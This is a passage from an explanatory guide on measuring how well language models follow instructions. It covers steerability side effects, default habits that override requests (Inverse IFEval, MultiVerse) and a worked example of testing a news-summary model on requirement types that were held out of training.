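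Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure such side effects for properties that vary by degree. Suppose a text scores 0.4 for reading difficulty and 0.5 for formality, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A user asks for a difficulty of 0.6 and no change in formality, but the new version scores 0.5 and 0.7. Miscalibration is the error in the requested direction divided by the requested change. The side-effect score is the unwanted movement divided by the total movement:

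$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{0.6-0.5}{0.6-0.4} = 0.5, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.1^2+0.2^2}} \approx 0.89$$

Chang and colleagues found this pattern in real models, which tended to make a text more formal when asked only to make it harder to read. Llama 3.3 70B had one of the lowest median side-effect scores, but it was still 0.72. The model also did worse when asked to make a text harder to read but less formal than when asked to make it both harder to read and more formal.

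More detailed prompts did not solve the problem. Reinforcement learning reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's average distance from the target (0.300 to 0.119), but its side-effect score rose slightly (0.147 to 0.160). The original model's side-effect score was low partly because it had copied the text unchanged in 13% of cases.

### Habits that override a request

A change can also fail because the model keeps doing what it usually does. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested this by giving models the same question with two instructions, such as to choose the correct option and to choose an incorrect one. They took the questions that a model answered correctly under the ordinary instruction and calculated the failure rate as the share it still answered correctly when told not to.

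The news builder can use the same calculation for format. If the model writes a paragraph for 95 of 100 articles by default, and still does so for 19 of those 95 when asked for bullet points, the failure rate is 19/95, or 20%.

On a set of reading questions, the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) failed 95.7% of the time, and the largest (27 billion) failed 4.2% of the time. Models with 4 or 9 billion parameters were the most sensitive to how the unusual instruction was worded. Middling failure rates are hard to interpret because a model choosing at random among four options would pick the correct one 25% of the time, almost exactly the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate on these questions.

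*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 prompts that go against common habits in instruction-tuning data. They ask for code without comments, deliberate spelling mistakes, or ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs, for example. The best model in the study, OpenAI's o3, scored 75.7% on the English prompts. A large Qwen3 model scored 54.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 40.3% without it. The version without reasoning ranked 5th on IFEval but 15th on Inverse IFEval.

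The researchers blame habits from supervised fine-tuning, but they didn't vary the training data, so some of these requests may just be difficult. One category uses an ordinary request, a multiple-choice question, but none of the options is correct and the model has to point this out unprompted.

Newer models still break instructions that change their default behaviour. *MultiVerse* (2026) tested agents including GPT-6 Astra and found that they most often broke instructions about what to say and how to format it, when to ask for clarification, and which procedures to follow, although GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of the instructions about clarification. For some tasks, annotators kept adding instructions until a reference model failed, so the benchmark is probably harder than ordinary use.

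### Trying requirements that were not in training

The last part of the test uses the types of requirement that the builder kept out of the training data. Suppose there are three. The builder tests the model on each, using the 100 articles, before and after training, and compares the results with those for a word limit, which was in the training data.

| Requirement | In training? | Before | After |
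|---|---|---|---|
| Stay under 60 words | yes | 68 | 91 |
| Put street names in capitals | no | 55 | 72 |
| Name no individuals | no | 80 | 83 |
| End with the article's date | no | 74 | 58 |

The average score on the three new types rises only from 69.7 to 71.0 because a large drop on dates nearly cancels a large improvement on street names. With 100 articles, each score has a standard error of about four or five points, so the change from 80 to 83 could easily be noise, while the other two changes are probably real.

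If most training summaries ended with what the council will do next, the drop may mean that the model learned to end that way whatever the user asks. The builder can check the training responses for this pattern, then add examples with other endings and instructions that request them. Dates at the end will then no longer be an unseen requirement, so the next test will need a new one. A public benchmark such as IFBench can supply more unfamiliar requirements, though few will resemble what residents ask for.
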